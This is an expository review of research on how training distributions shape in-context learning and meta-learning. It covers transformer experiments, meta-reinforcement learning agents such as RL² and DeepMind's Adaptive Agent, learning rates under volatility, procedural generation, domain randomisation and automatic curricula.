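Unlike much of the evidence on scaling, this experiment changes the training distribution and holds the model fixed. When Raventós and colleagues did vary the model, adding layers or width to a small transformer raised the number of training tasks it needed, and widening a larger one made no difference. That fits Gwern's argument about memorising, since a bigger network has room for more separate solutions. Above the turning point, the transformer also had a higher training loss than the method based only on the training tasks. It could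 solve new tasks because it had not fully minimised that loss, so a lower loss would not have meant better adaptation.

More varied data also helped more than extra data in an experiment on ordinary generalisation. Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a model to name the shapes of coloured objects and withheld certain combinations of shape and colour. With eight colours, the model nearly always failed on the withheld combinations, and extra images of the same kind made it slightly worse. With 216 colours, its accuracy rose by up to 89 percentage points, and it did far better than with the full eight-colour set even when trained on a quarter as many images.

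In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to train a transformer to learn unfamiliar tasks from examples in its context. They made thousands of training tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and gained nothing from seeing examples. With more, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given. It needed at least 8,192 tasks before it could learn unfamiliar ones. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) cites evidence that mixing different kinds of mathematical function in training shortens such plateaus.

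After training only on tasks made from digits, Kirsch's transformer could learn to classify pictures of clothing. Given 99 labelled examples, it classified the hundredth correctly 62 per cent of the time without any change to its parameters. Ordinary gradient descent, which updates a network's parameters after each example, reached 51 per cent. On small colour photographs the transformer was right only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, so its learning method was general but not very powerful.

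An LSTM scored 28 per cent on the clothing pictures. Across several architectures, Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's working memory predicted its performance better than its number of parameters did. A recurrent network must store everything it has read in a fixed set of numbers, while a transformer keeps a record of every item. This difference in memory probably accounts for much of Chan's result, since networks with the same number of parameters can have very different amounts of memory. It also explains why Genewein and colleagues could train an LSTM to predict coin flips well, as that task requires only two running counts.

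### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues had noticed that some of their models lost part of their in-context learning as training went on. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by training for up to 50 million steps, where the earlier work had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning rose and then declined as the network slowly came to rely on stored labels instead. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have noticed nothing wrong. Every training sequence contained the answer, so the network had no need to switch.

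Deeper networks lost the ability too. More characters, or moderately uneven character frequencies, delayed the loss, and a penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent it. Singh and colleagues didn't test large language models, but they suggest that the huge vocabulary and uneven frequencies of language may be why nobody had reported the loss in those models.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. The network recalled a character's label from training, but gave it only if that label appeared in the context. The second layer, which copies a label from the context to the output, barely changed during the switch. In-context learning may appear because it can use this layer while the slower hybrid strategy is still developing.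 In-context learning persisted when the context included the same image as the question, instead of another drawing of the same character.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, October 2026) predicts when the changeover will happen. It extends the coin example to documents on D topics, where each topic is a set of probabilities for K words. The general solution is again to add one to every count. Learning this solution means estimating about K² numbers, however many topics there are, while learning the topics means estimating about D × K. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is roughly 1,000 numbers against 16,000. The model therefore learns the general solution first, then replaces it with knowledge of the specific topics once the number of training tokens exceeds D × K. One-layer transformers changed over where the theory predicted, and the prediction used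 no constants fitted to the results.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the fading is inevitable as data grows, unless something constrains the model. Raventós and colleagues found no sign of it above their turning point, even after training a small model four times as long. Still longer training might have produced it, although they argue from the shape of the learning curves that their models were not undertrained. The question may not matter much for language models, because the web covers so many topics, including so many rare ones, that a model may never see enough text to make the general method redundant.

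The rise and fall doesn't depend on transformers either. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reproduces it with kernel regression, an older statistical method that compares inputs by a fixed measure of similarity. As the training data grew, the method first learned the average task, then an approximation of the general solution, and finally the individual training tasks. At least in this simple problem, the content and amount of the data are enough to produce the pattern.

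### A fixed dataset with changing tasks

These results show that a model can learn to adapt from a static dataset, which undercuts one argument for changing environments, that static data can teach only fixed skills. The file of coin tosses is fixed, but training on it teaches adaptation because the coin changes from one sequence to the next. Similarly, a chess column, a Finnish recipe and a server log each follow their own rules, and a model reading them in turn has to work out which rules apply. In the terms of the card club, a fixed collection of text has task diversity without drift.

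The argument for training in changing environments still largely holds. A network trained on coins whose bias stays fixed throughout a sequence gets no practice in checking whether the bias has changed. To train that skill, *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) had to use coins whose bias switched partway through a sequence. What a model learns in context is also lost when the context ends, because its parameters don't change.

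### Selecting a known pattern or learning a new one

One objection is that the Bayesian formula's list of sources is fixed in advance, so adapting may simply mean choosing among patterns the model already has.

Some evidence fits this view. In 2022, Min and colleagues found that randomising the labels in a prompt's examples hardly affected performance on certain text tasks, as *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) reports. A model learning from the labels should have done much worse. The examples may have mainly shown the model what kind of task it was.

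Genewein and colleagues found a firmer limit when they trained networks on coins of every possible bias and then searched for prompts that would make the networks ideal predictors in other situations. They succeeded for a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time, using optimised numerical vectors in place of ordinary tokens. No kind of prompt worked for the two-coin problem, where the coin has one of two possible biases, though retraining the parameters did. A prompt acts as evidence about one coin, so a longer prompt narrows the prediction towards a single bias and can't restrict the possibilities to exactly two.

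However, Chan's transformers did almost as well on new characters as on familiar ones. Once past the turning point, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues beat the best possible selector on tasks far from any in training. They also beat a version of the selector that treated each training task as a blurred region instead of a point. Estimating unknown weights from examples is learning in the ordinary sense, even if the model only had to select "weighted sum" and fill in the weights, since every new task still had that form. It is unclear how far beyond the training tasks this learning can reach. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) cites a transformer that had trained on linear and cosine functions and failed on combinations of the two.

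Breslow and colleagues tested a much bigger jump in their own experiment, using Evo2, a model that mixes attention and convolution and was trained to predict DNA. They tested it on 100 rules for turning one string of eight bits into another, such as reversing it, and wrote the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters. After 128 examples, the two larger versions got more than 40 per cent of new strings right, well above the score for always guessing the most common output. Evo2 can't have recalled these rules from text about computing. Its training may still have helped with the easier ones, since DNA contains many repeated stretches and the model was best at copying and local changes.

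The language model Qwen3 reached nearly 35 per cent when the bits appeared as random digits. It did far better when the prompt contained ordinary 0s and 1s, which it knew from training. So the model can apparently learn an unfamiliar rule but still relies heavily on recall when it can. Evo2 improved a good deal between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but very little between 7 billion and 40 billion. Size also mattered in language models, where in-context learning was not apparent at small sizes, according to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026).

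Learning is harder to separate from recall in models trained on the whole web because, as *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) points out, the overlap between training and test data is often difficult to measure. *CL-bench* (2026) tries to avoid this problem with 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge supplied in the prompt. GPT-5.1, the best model it tested, solved 23.7 per cent of them. Stronger models have come out since, so the figure does not show what models can do now, but it does show that a model could be very good at familiar work and still make poor use of new information in its prompt.

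## Why changing rules train an agent to learn

A model that learns in context uses the examples in its input, but an agent has to gather its own because it sees the reward only for the action it took. To adapt to a new environment, it needs a way to explore and to draw conclusions from what it observes. Researchers can write such a learning procedure by hand, or they can train a network in many different environments until it develops one. The main technical argument for training agents where the rules change is that the network might develop such a procedure.

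### The inner and outer loops

In meta-learning, a slow outer loop shapes a learner whose fast inner loop adapts to each task. As a formula, the outer loop looks for

min over θ of E[ L_T(φ_T) ], where φ_T = Adapt(θ, D_T)

T is a task drawn from a distribution p(T), and D_T is the data the learner gets from it. Adapt is the inner loop, which adjusts the shared parameters θ to the task to produce φ_T. L_T is the loss on fresh data from the same task, and E is the average over tasks. The objective measures only the loss after adaptation, whereas ordinary training would minimise the loss of θ itself.

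Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed a method known as MAML, whose inner loop is just one or a few steps of gradient descent:

φ_T = θ − α∇L_T(θ)

The gradient ∇L_T(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Take a model with one parameter and two tasks, A with the loss 2θ² and B with the loss ½(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both tasks settles at θ = 2, a compromise. With α = 0.25, a single step reaches the minimum of task A from any starting point, but covers only a quarter of the distance to the minimum of task B. MAML's outer loop minimizes the loss after this step, so the best starting point is θ = 10. The loss on task A is 200 there before adaptation, but after one step the loss on both tasks is zero.

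The idea is much older than MAML. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, traces it to his 1987 diploma thesis, which applied an evolutionary search over programs to itself so that it also evolved better ways of searching. He reserves the term "true metalearning" for systems that can rewrite their own learning algorithm in any computable way. MAML would hardly qualify, since it learns only the starting point for an ordinary learning algorithm.

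Evolutionary search was too slow for networks with many parameters. In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) replaced it with gradient descent, the usual way to train recurrent networks. Each training sequence consisted of examples of one mathematical function. At each step, the network received a new input and the correct answer to the previous step, and had to predict the function's value. It didn't receive the current answer because it could have copied it. The network could use the earlier answers to work out which function it faced, and store what it found in its memory.

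After training on 128 quadratic functions of two variables, an LSTM could approximate a new one from about 35 examples. Exact algebra needs only six noise-free examples, because such a function has six coefficients, so the network's method wasn't optimal. But training had produced that method from random starting parameters, without anyone programming it. On a simpler set of logical functions, the LSTM succeeded but older kinds of recurrent network failed, so the architecture mattered too.

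### An agent that learns with frozen parameters

Two papers from November 2016 extended this approach to reinforcement learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues) trained recurrent networks in almost the same way.

RL² trains an agent in randomly drawn environments without telling it which one it is in. At each step, the agent's network receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. The agent plays several episodes in each environment, and its memory resets only when a new environment begins. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's parameters to raise the total reward across those episodes. For the final test, the researchers freeze the parameters, so anything the agent learns about a new environment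 has to be in its memory.

The agent needs to receive its past rewards as inputs. When Wang and colleagues removed rewards from the inputs, their agents did no better than chance. Scoring the agent on the whole series of episodes also makes exploration worthwhile. In a maze, an agent that spends the first episode finding the target can go straight to it in the next. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this objective implicitly requires quick exploration, so exploration needs no separate reward.

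Both groups tested their agents on bandit problems, in which a player chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and 100 pulls, RL² won 78.7 times on average. The Gittins index, a mathematically derived strategy close to the best possible, won 78.3 times, and random choice won 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² fell behind, winning 438.9 times to the index's 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to copy the index's choices, and it did as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. This fits the theory in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) that such an agent approaches the best possible policy if the network is expressive enough and its training finds the overall optimum.

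The learned procedure can also exploit patterns that a general-purpose method misses. Wang and colleagues built a game with eleven slot machines and five pulls. Nine machines paid 1, one paid 5, and the last paid an amount, never more than 1, that revealed which machine paid 5. A random pull among the other ten paid 1.4 on average, compared with 0.55 for the informative machine. The trained agent still pulled the informative machine first, then used its remaining four pulls on the machine that paid 5. Thompson sampling, a standard method, searched for the best machine by trying candidates, even when the researchers gave it the true odds.

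Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, present evidence that the memory of such an agent acts as a belief about which task it faces. That is close to a small world model, though nobody designed one. Another of the 2016 experiments also suggests that the agent learns a model of its task. The agent's first choice, left or right, usually led to one of two places but occasionally to the other, and one place gave rewards far more often. Suppose the agent chose left, arrived by the rare route and got a reward. It would go left again if it only repeated rewarded actions, but right if it took into account that right usually leads to the place that gave the reward. The trained network went right, even though its training algorithm works by strengthening rewarded actions. Wang and colleagues caution that this behaviour can be interpreted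 in other ways.

### How much to learn from each outcome

In these bandit problems, the odds stay the same until a new problem begins, so the agent can find the best machine and then stop learning. A simple calculation shows what happens when the odds change during a problem.

Suppose an agent tracks the average payoff of one machine. At each step the true average moves by a random amount with variance q, which measures volatility. The agent sees an outcome that equals the true average plus noise with variance r. It then updates its estimate:

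new estimate = old estimate + K × (outcome − old estimate)

K is the learning rate. If it is 0, the agent ignores the outcome, and if it is 1, the agent forgets everything else. Piray and Daw start from the Kalman filter, the formula for the best K when q and r are known. Let P be the variance of the agent's uncertainty just before an outcome. Then

K = P / (P + r)

The outcome reduces the uncertainty to (1 − K)P, and the next movement of the true average adds q. Eventually these effects balance, so that P = (1 − K)P + q, or KP = q. Replacing P with q/K in the formula for K gives rK² + qK − q = 0, and the positive solution is

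K = (−q + √(q² + 4qr)) / 2r

With r = 1, K is about 0.62 for q = 1, about 0.10 for q = 0.01 and exactly 0 for q = 0. K depends only on the ratio of q to r, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* notes, so doubling both leaves K unchanged.

When q is 0, the best learning rate shrinks towards zero as evidence accumulates. An agent that starts out knowing nothing should average all its outcomes, so the thousandth one counts for a thousandth of the estimate. If the payoff then changes, the agent needs another thousand outcomes to move halfway to the new value, while an agent with K = 0.10 needs about seven. But as long as the payoff stays the same, the averaging agent does better because noise shifts its estimate less. Training in a world with fixed rules therefore rewards an agent for learning less and less from each new outcome.

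The formula assumes gradual change, but rules often change all at once. The best learning rate is then low while predictions are accurate and jumps after a run of surprises. Still, Piray and Daw report that extended versions of the filter, which estimate volatility as they go, also raise their learning rate when sudden reversals become frequent.

### People and networks in volatile conditions

People's behaviour roughly matches the calculation. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In the stable phase, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time for 120 rounds. In the volatile phase, which lasted 170 rounds, one colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, and that colour switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 rounds. Half the participants had the volatile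 phase first.

The participants learned faster from each outcome in the volatile phase. Their average learning rates were within one standard error of those of an ideal Bayesian learner, which also predicted individual choices better than simpler models that the researchers had tuned to each person. When people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner, the difference between phases was only a trend. The experiment also couldn't vary noise separately from volatility because, as Piray and Daw explain, the noise in a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its probability. The result therefore shows that people respond to volatility, but not how well they tell it apart from noise.

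Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave the same task to a recurrent network. They first trained it on episodes with varying volatility, to stand in for the experience people bring to a laboratory, and then froze its parameters. Like the participants, the network learned faster in volatile periods and slower in stable ones. About 37 per cent of the units in its memory tracked the current volatility. The algorithm that trained the network had a learning rate of 0.00005, thousands of times smaller than the rates the network used within the task, so the network had not simply copied that algorithm.

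Size can't explain this ability. The LSTM in an earlier version of the experiment, from the 2016 paper, had only 48 units, or roughly 10,000 parameters. It still adjusted its learning rate and outperformed a standard rule with the best fixed rate. However, a comparison with a network trained only on stable episodes would have better tested whether volatile training was responsible.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, come closer to that comparison, although they varied the differences between episodes instead of the volatility within them. Their agents chose between a safe machine that always paid 0 and a risky one whose average payoff changed from episode to episode, around a mean of −1. The researchers used the same kind of network throughout and varied how widely this average ranged and how noisy the individual payoffs were.

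When the risky machine's average payoff varied very little between episodes, the trained agents always took the safe machine, even in test episodes where the risky one was better. This was the right policy for their training, because with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the risky machine is better in fewer than one episode in 2,000. The agents also did not explore when payoffs were so noisy that they could not identify the better machine in time to benefit. In the remaining conditions they explored and learned. The boundary between these outcomes was sharp, and with longer episodes the agents learned under more conditions. Near the boundary, 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting parameters split into two groups, one that learned and one that never tried the risky machine.

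This is good evidence that the training distribution can determine whether a network learns at all. It also means that variety isn't enough by itself. The differences between tasks must affect which action is best, and the agent must have time to discover them.

### The case from neuroscience

Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025) argue in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* that animals adapt to change in ways current AI doesn't. In experiments where the rule changes without warning, animals often need only a few attempts to learn the new one. Their performance and neural activity tend to jump suddenly at the same time. They keep exploring even while a rule is stable. When a behaviour is no longer rewarded, they suppress it without forgetting it, and can resume it quickly if the reward returns.

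AI models, by contrast, usually train once on a huge dataset and then keep their parameters fixed. Retraining is slow and can erase older skills. Learning in context is fast, but Durstewitz and colleagues think it mostly recombines what a model learned in training. They attribute the animals' advantage to two kinds of mechanism. Neural activity can settle into new patterns without changing the connections between neurons, and some connections can change very quickly. In the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, one or a few experiences can produce a lasting memory within seconds.

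The argument from neural activity is weaker than it looks, because a recurrent network already adapts in this way when its parameters are frozen. The 2018 paper proposes that the brain does the same, with dopamine, a chemical signal tied to unexpected reward, slowly training the prefrontal cortex to work as a fast learning system of its own. One would also expect a learner to keep exploring under stable rules if the rules often changed in its past, since they may well change again.

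Animals also owe some of their speed to preparation, because experimenters usually familiarise them with a task in stages. In a 1949 study by Harry Harlow, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. They were slow at first, but after practising with many pairs they needed only one attempt to learn which object hid the food. Wang and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial agent using pictures, although only 14 of 50 training runs reached top performance. A fair comparison of how fast animals and agents learn would also have to include evolution, which Dupoux, LeCun and Malik treat as an outer loop around learning within a lifetime.

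A more convincing difference is that connections in an animal's brain can change quickly and stay changed. A network with frozen weights loses everything it learned about a task when its memory resets, whereas an animal can keep what it learned from a single experience for years.

Durstewitz and colleagues write that even the most advanced AI systems haven't matched the flexibility of small animal brains, and they mention the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1. Later tests give this some support. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examined Centaur, a language model fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In the test, one option paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent for 50 rounds, and then the odds reversed. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly away from its old choice, and in some runs it didn't shift at all. Its training data had included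 a task with several such reversals, but it learned to imitate choices rather than to earn rewards, which may be why exposure to changing rules was not enough.

Language models do better when they train on the rewards themselves. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained on bandit problems with one type of payoff remained competitive on another type. A model with 7 billion parameters improved through trial and error, while one with 3 billion struggled without a hand-designed strategy to learn from. However, the paper tested transfer between problems, not rules that change during play. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still lists policies that stay flexible in dynamic environments as a goal for future work. The models in these tests are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so the results can't show whether animals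 still have the advantage.

### Too much change, and change of the wrong kind

Volatile training is useful only if rules last long enough for the agent to discover and benefit from them, so more volatility doesn't always increase the pressure to learn. As q grows, K approaches 1, and the agent should take the latest outcome as its estimate and ignore everything earlier. Other kinds of change can make even the latest outcome useless, such as when an experimenter picks the coin anew before every toss.

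The outer loop is also limited because it assumes a fixed distribution of tasks. MAML samples tasks from p(T) throughout training, and Duan and colleagues assume a known distribution from which they can draw environments. Even in volatile tasks, where the odds may change within an episode, training fixes how often and in what ways they can change. The agent's fast learning procedure is fitted to those patterns, so it is not guaranteed to work under drift, when new games replace the old ones.

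In the 2016 experiments, some agents trained on pairs of machines whose odds of winning always added up to 100 per cent, so a loss on one was evidence for the other. When the odds were unrelated, these agents did worse than agents that had trained on machines with unrelated odds. But agents that had seen only odds of 25 and 75 per cent did well on any other pair that added up to 100 per cent. The learned procedure depends on the structure shared by the training tasks, but it can also work on new tasks with that structure.

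Schmidhuber describes a design from 1994 that avoids the assumption of repeated, independent tasks. Its agent has a single life without resets and can modify its own policy, including the part that makes the modifications. It keeps only changes that increase its rate of reward. He says this worked well in challenging experiments, when computation cost 100,000 times as much as in 2020. His 1987 thesis had already added further loops above the second. An extra loop could teach an agent to cope with a changing supply of tasks, but it would need many examples of such changes, and these would also have to come from some distribution.

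## Training agents across many generated environments

Training an agent to learn can take thousands of different environments, too many to build by hand. Researchers instead write programs to generate them, and then have to decide which ones the agent should practise on.

### Procedural generation

In procedural generation, a program builds an environment, such as a level of a video game, from a random number. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are generated this way. The levels of each game differ in layout, graphics, and where and when objects appear, but they follow the same rules.

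Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game to find out how many levels an agent needs before it can play new ones. Every agent practised for 200 million steps. Agents trained on few levels played those levels well but did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels. In many games, agents with more levels eventually scored higher even on the levels they had trained on, despite having less practice on each, apparently because practice on some levels helped with others.

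In a second experiment, every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next one each time it succeeded. The agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers put levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Wider networks, with about 4 and 16 times the parameters, did better on new levels even when the number of training levels stayed at 500, so size can improve generalisation without extra variety. But Procgen's games need very little memory, and the tests used new levels of familiar games, not games with new rules.

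### Domain randomisation and the robot hand

Domain randomisation varies the physics and appearance of a simulator, including friction, gravity, delays and lighting. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so researchers train the agent on many variations, hoping that the real world will fall within their range.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes neural networks trained entirely in simulation to manipulate the cube with a real five-fingered hand. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the networks had to track the cube and turn it without dropping it. A vision network trained without randomising the simulation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

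The team at OpenAI used a program to set the ranges automatically. Training began with a single simulation that matched measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one physical parameter to one end of its current range, drew the others at random and measured the agent's average score. It widened the range by a fixed step if the score was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if the score was below a lower one.

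The researchers compared hand-tuned and automatic ranges on a simpler task, in which the hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with hand-tuned ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. One trained for the same time with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. The two policies differed only in their training distribution, which is good evidence that the distribution mattered, although each real-world figure comes from just ten attempts. A larger and longer training run with even wider ranges averaged 32.0 on the real hand.

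The control network was an LSTM. Akkaya and colleagues expected that if the environments varied enough, the network would be unable to store a solution for each one and would have to learn about the current one as it went along. They report clear signs of such learning in the network's memory while it was in use. The scores on the real hand aren't enough to prove this, since a policy that worked under any friction without adapting would also score well. Training the policy for the cube took about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

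### Choosing tasks at the edge of an agent's ability

Widening the ranges automatically is an automatic curriculum, which adjusts the training tasks to what the agent can currently do. When Akkaya and colleagues used fixed ranges from the start, training was slower, and wider ranges made it take even longer.

A more general way to choose tasks is by regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have earned and what it did earn:

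Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of V(π′, μ) − V(π, μ)

As in Legg and Hutter's formula, π is the agent's policy, μ is the environment and V is the expected total reward. The maximum is over all possible policies π′. Suppose the best policy would earn 10 points on a task. An agent that earns 9 has a regret of 1, while one that earns 3 has a regret of 7. If the task is impossible, even the best policy earns nothing, so the regret is 0. Choosing tasks with high regret therefore avoids tasks that the agent has mastered or that no agent could solve, but it doesn't exclude solvable tasks that are far too hard for the agent.

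The best policy for a new task is usually unknown, so researchers must estimate regret, for instance from the agent's errors in predicting its own reward. Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates and trains the agent only on those. It occasionally tries a random new task, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if the new task's estimate is higher.

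### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind combined this kind of curriculum with the approach of RL², in which an agent keeps its memory over several episodes of the same task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) calls the result the Adaptive Agent. The agent trained in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. An earlier version of XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), already varied the goals, the landscape and the other players. XLand 2.0 added rules about how objects interact. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and other objects appear. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

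In training, the agent had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each on every task. The researchers then froze its parameters and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. Extra episodes raised its score on more than 80 per cent of these tasks. On 30 further tasks designed by people, the agent improved about as quickly as human players, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

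The researchers also varied one ingredient at a time:

| What varied | Values compared | Effect on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt, and the transformer did best. |
| Choice of tasks | Random, filtered by a simple test, prioritised level replay | Both curricula did much better than random choice, and replay did best. |
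| Model size | 6 million to 265 million parameters in the transformer | Larger models did better, especially with more episodes. |
| Memory length | 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories did better, especially with more episodes. |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | More tasks helped, and helped the larger model more. |

This experiment shows that model size and task diversity work together, but it can't fully show whether size helps without diversity, because even the smaller pool had 200 million tasks. Bauer and colleagues suspect that large models are especially prone to overfitting when tasks are few. This fits the finding of Raventós and colleagues that enlarging a small transformer raised the number of tasks it needed. Simple tasks can also limit the benefit of size, even when there are just as many of them. In Procgen, however, larger networks did better with only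 500 levels, so size can help when diversity is modest.

Training on more tasks also improved the smaller model, so diversity helped without extra size. But varied training is of little use to an agent that can't remember what it has just tried. The plain recurrent network didn't adapt, even though it had the same total size as the transformer and the same kind of varied training.

When trained from scratch, a model with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. It did better only when it spent the first 4 billion frames of training learning partly from a smaller, already trained agent, by imitating it. All the models in the size comparison had this help. Even so, the largest wasn't always the best choice once the researchers accounted for how much computation each model used.

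The amount of practice on each task mattered too. Agents trained on up to six episodes per task stopped improving after 13 episodes. Agents with a longer memory that were trained on up to 24 episodes per task kept improving for over half an hour. Lengthening the memory without adding episodes did not help.

### Recognising an environment or learning it

An agent may adapt to a new task by working out its rules or by identifying which familiar task it most resembles. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, call the first environment learning and the second environment recognition. They study the difference in world models that predict the next observation from an action and a record of earlier experience.

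A model that relies on recognition has stored a set of predictions for every training environment. It uses its context only to identify which environment it is in, just as the network in the coin example identified which coin was being flipped. A model that relies on learning builds its predictions from what has happened in its context, so it doesn't need stored predictions for that environment.

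Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error of each method in a new environment. The error is the total variation distance between the predicted and true probabilities, which runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1. In slightly simplified notation, the limits are:

Recognition: error ≤ min(c(n − 1)/√T, d) + b

Learning: error ≤ √(2 × O × S × A × ln(4O/δ)) / √T

T is the number of steps in the context, n is the number of training environments and c is a scaling factor. The largest difference between any two training environments is d, and b is the error of the stored model that best fits the new environment. O, S and A are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and δ is the probability that the second limit fails.

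As the context gets longer, the limit for learning shrinks towards zero, but the limit for recognition can't fall below b. A model that only recognises environments therefore keeps making errors in a truly new one, however long it spends there. More training environments raise the limit for recognition, and more complex ones raise the limit for learning, so the researchers infer that training on many simple environments should favour learning, while training on a few complex ones should favour recognition.

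The formulas indicate the direction of these effects, but not their size. In a tiny world with ten states, ten observations and two actions, with δ set to 0.05, the second limit applies only after about 12,000 steps and is then still 0.48. Comparing upper limits also can't prove which method has the smaller actual error, so the case depends on the experiments.

In one experiment, the models predicted the motion of a pole balanced on a cart, in versions that differed in gravity, masses and pole length. A model trained on four versions did well on those and badly on others. One trained on 8,000 versions did much better on new ones, but needed more than ten steps of context before it overtook the four-version model. The range of versions mattered as much as their number, as a model trained on 8,000 versions from a narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 from a wide range. The four-version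 model did better on new versions early in training than it did later, much like the models of Singh and colleagues that lost their in-context learning.

A second experiment separated the effects of diversity and context length. The models learned to predict the next image in recordings of walks through mazes. Each training set had 320 million images from either 128 or 32,000 mazes, in sequences of either 100 or 10,000 steps. The table shows the accuracy in new mazes after 10,000 steps, in decibels. A gain of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error.

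| | Training sequences of 100 steps | Training sequences of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes | 19.63 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes | 20.31 | 24.65 |

More mazes brought a gain of only 0.7 with short sequences, but 3.1 with long ones. These gains came from the training distribution, since the architecture and the number of images stayed the same. Architecture also mattered, since an LSTM-based model reached only 22.12 with the best of the four training sets.

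These models predict but don't act. A program that already knew the maze guided the recorded walks, with randomness that ranged from slight to almost total. An agent would have to find the informative parts of the maze for itself.

### The argument for an open-ended supply of tasks

Every task a generator produces comes from a program that someone has written. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a simulator can only offer the kinds of experience it was designed for. An agent has nothing more to learn there once it has mastered the tasks within its reach and the rest are far too hard. A fixed dataset has a similar problem because it is always incomplete and goes out of date. They give the example of a virtual assistant that can book taxis and buy products, which will not know about new products or events if its training stops.

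They propose training with two loops. The inner loop picks the most useful examples from the data or simulator at hand, as prioritised level replay does. The outer loop looks for useful data beyond that data or simulator and keeps adding it. In their terms, even XLand's 10⁴⁰ tasks would belong to the inner loop.

The Adaptive Agent's failures support this. It could not solve one hand-designed task that people could, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation is extremely rare in XLand. In early tests, human demonstrations helped a great deal on some tasks but could not make up for gaps in the training distribution.

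But the claim that general intelligence requires open-ended exploration is partly true by definition, because Jiang and colleagues equate general intelligence with a system that keeps becoming more general. A system that could already do everything people wanted, and then stopped improving, would not qualify. Their argument also assumes that the agent retains its old skills as it gains new ones, which is a difficult problem in itself. And not every gap in the training data requires more training, since an outdated assistant could read about a new product in its context. It is unclear how large a gap learning from context can fill.

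### Worlds generated by neural networks

Researchers can have a neural network generate the world instead of writing a simulator by hand. Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a prompt into a scene and predict how it changes as a user or an agent acts. This makes them world models, but here they are used to train the agent and are not part of it. The NeurIPS abstract *Keynote #9 Genie 3* says that Genie 3 runs at 24 frames per second, stays consistent for minutes and can change the world when the user types a request. The abstract presents such models as a way to give agents an "unlimited curriculum".

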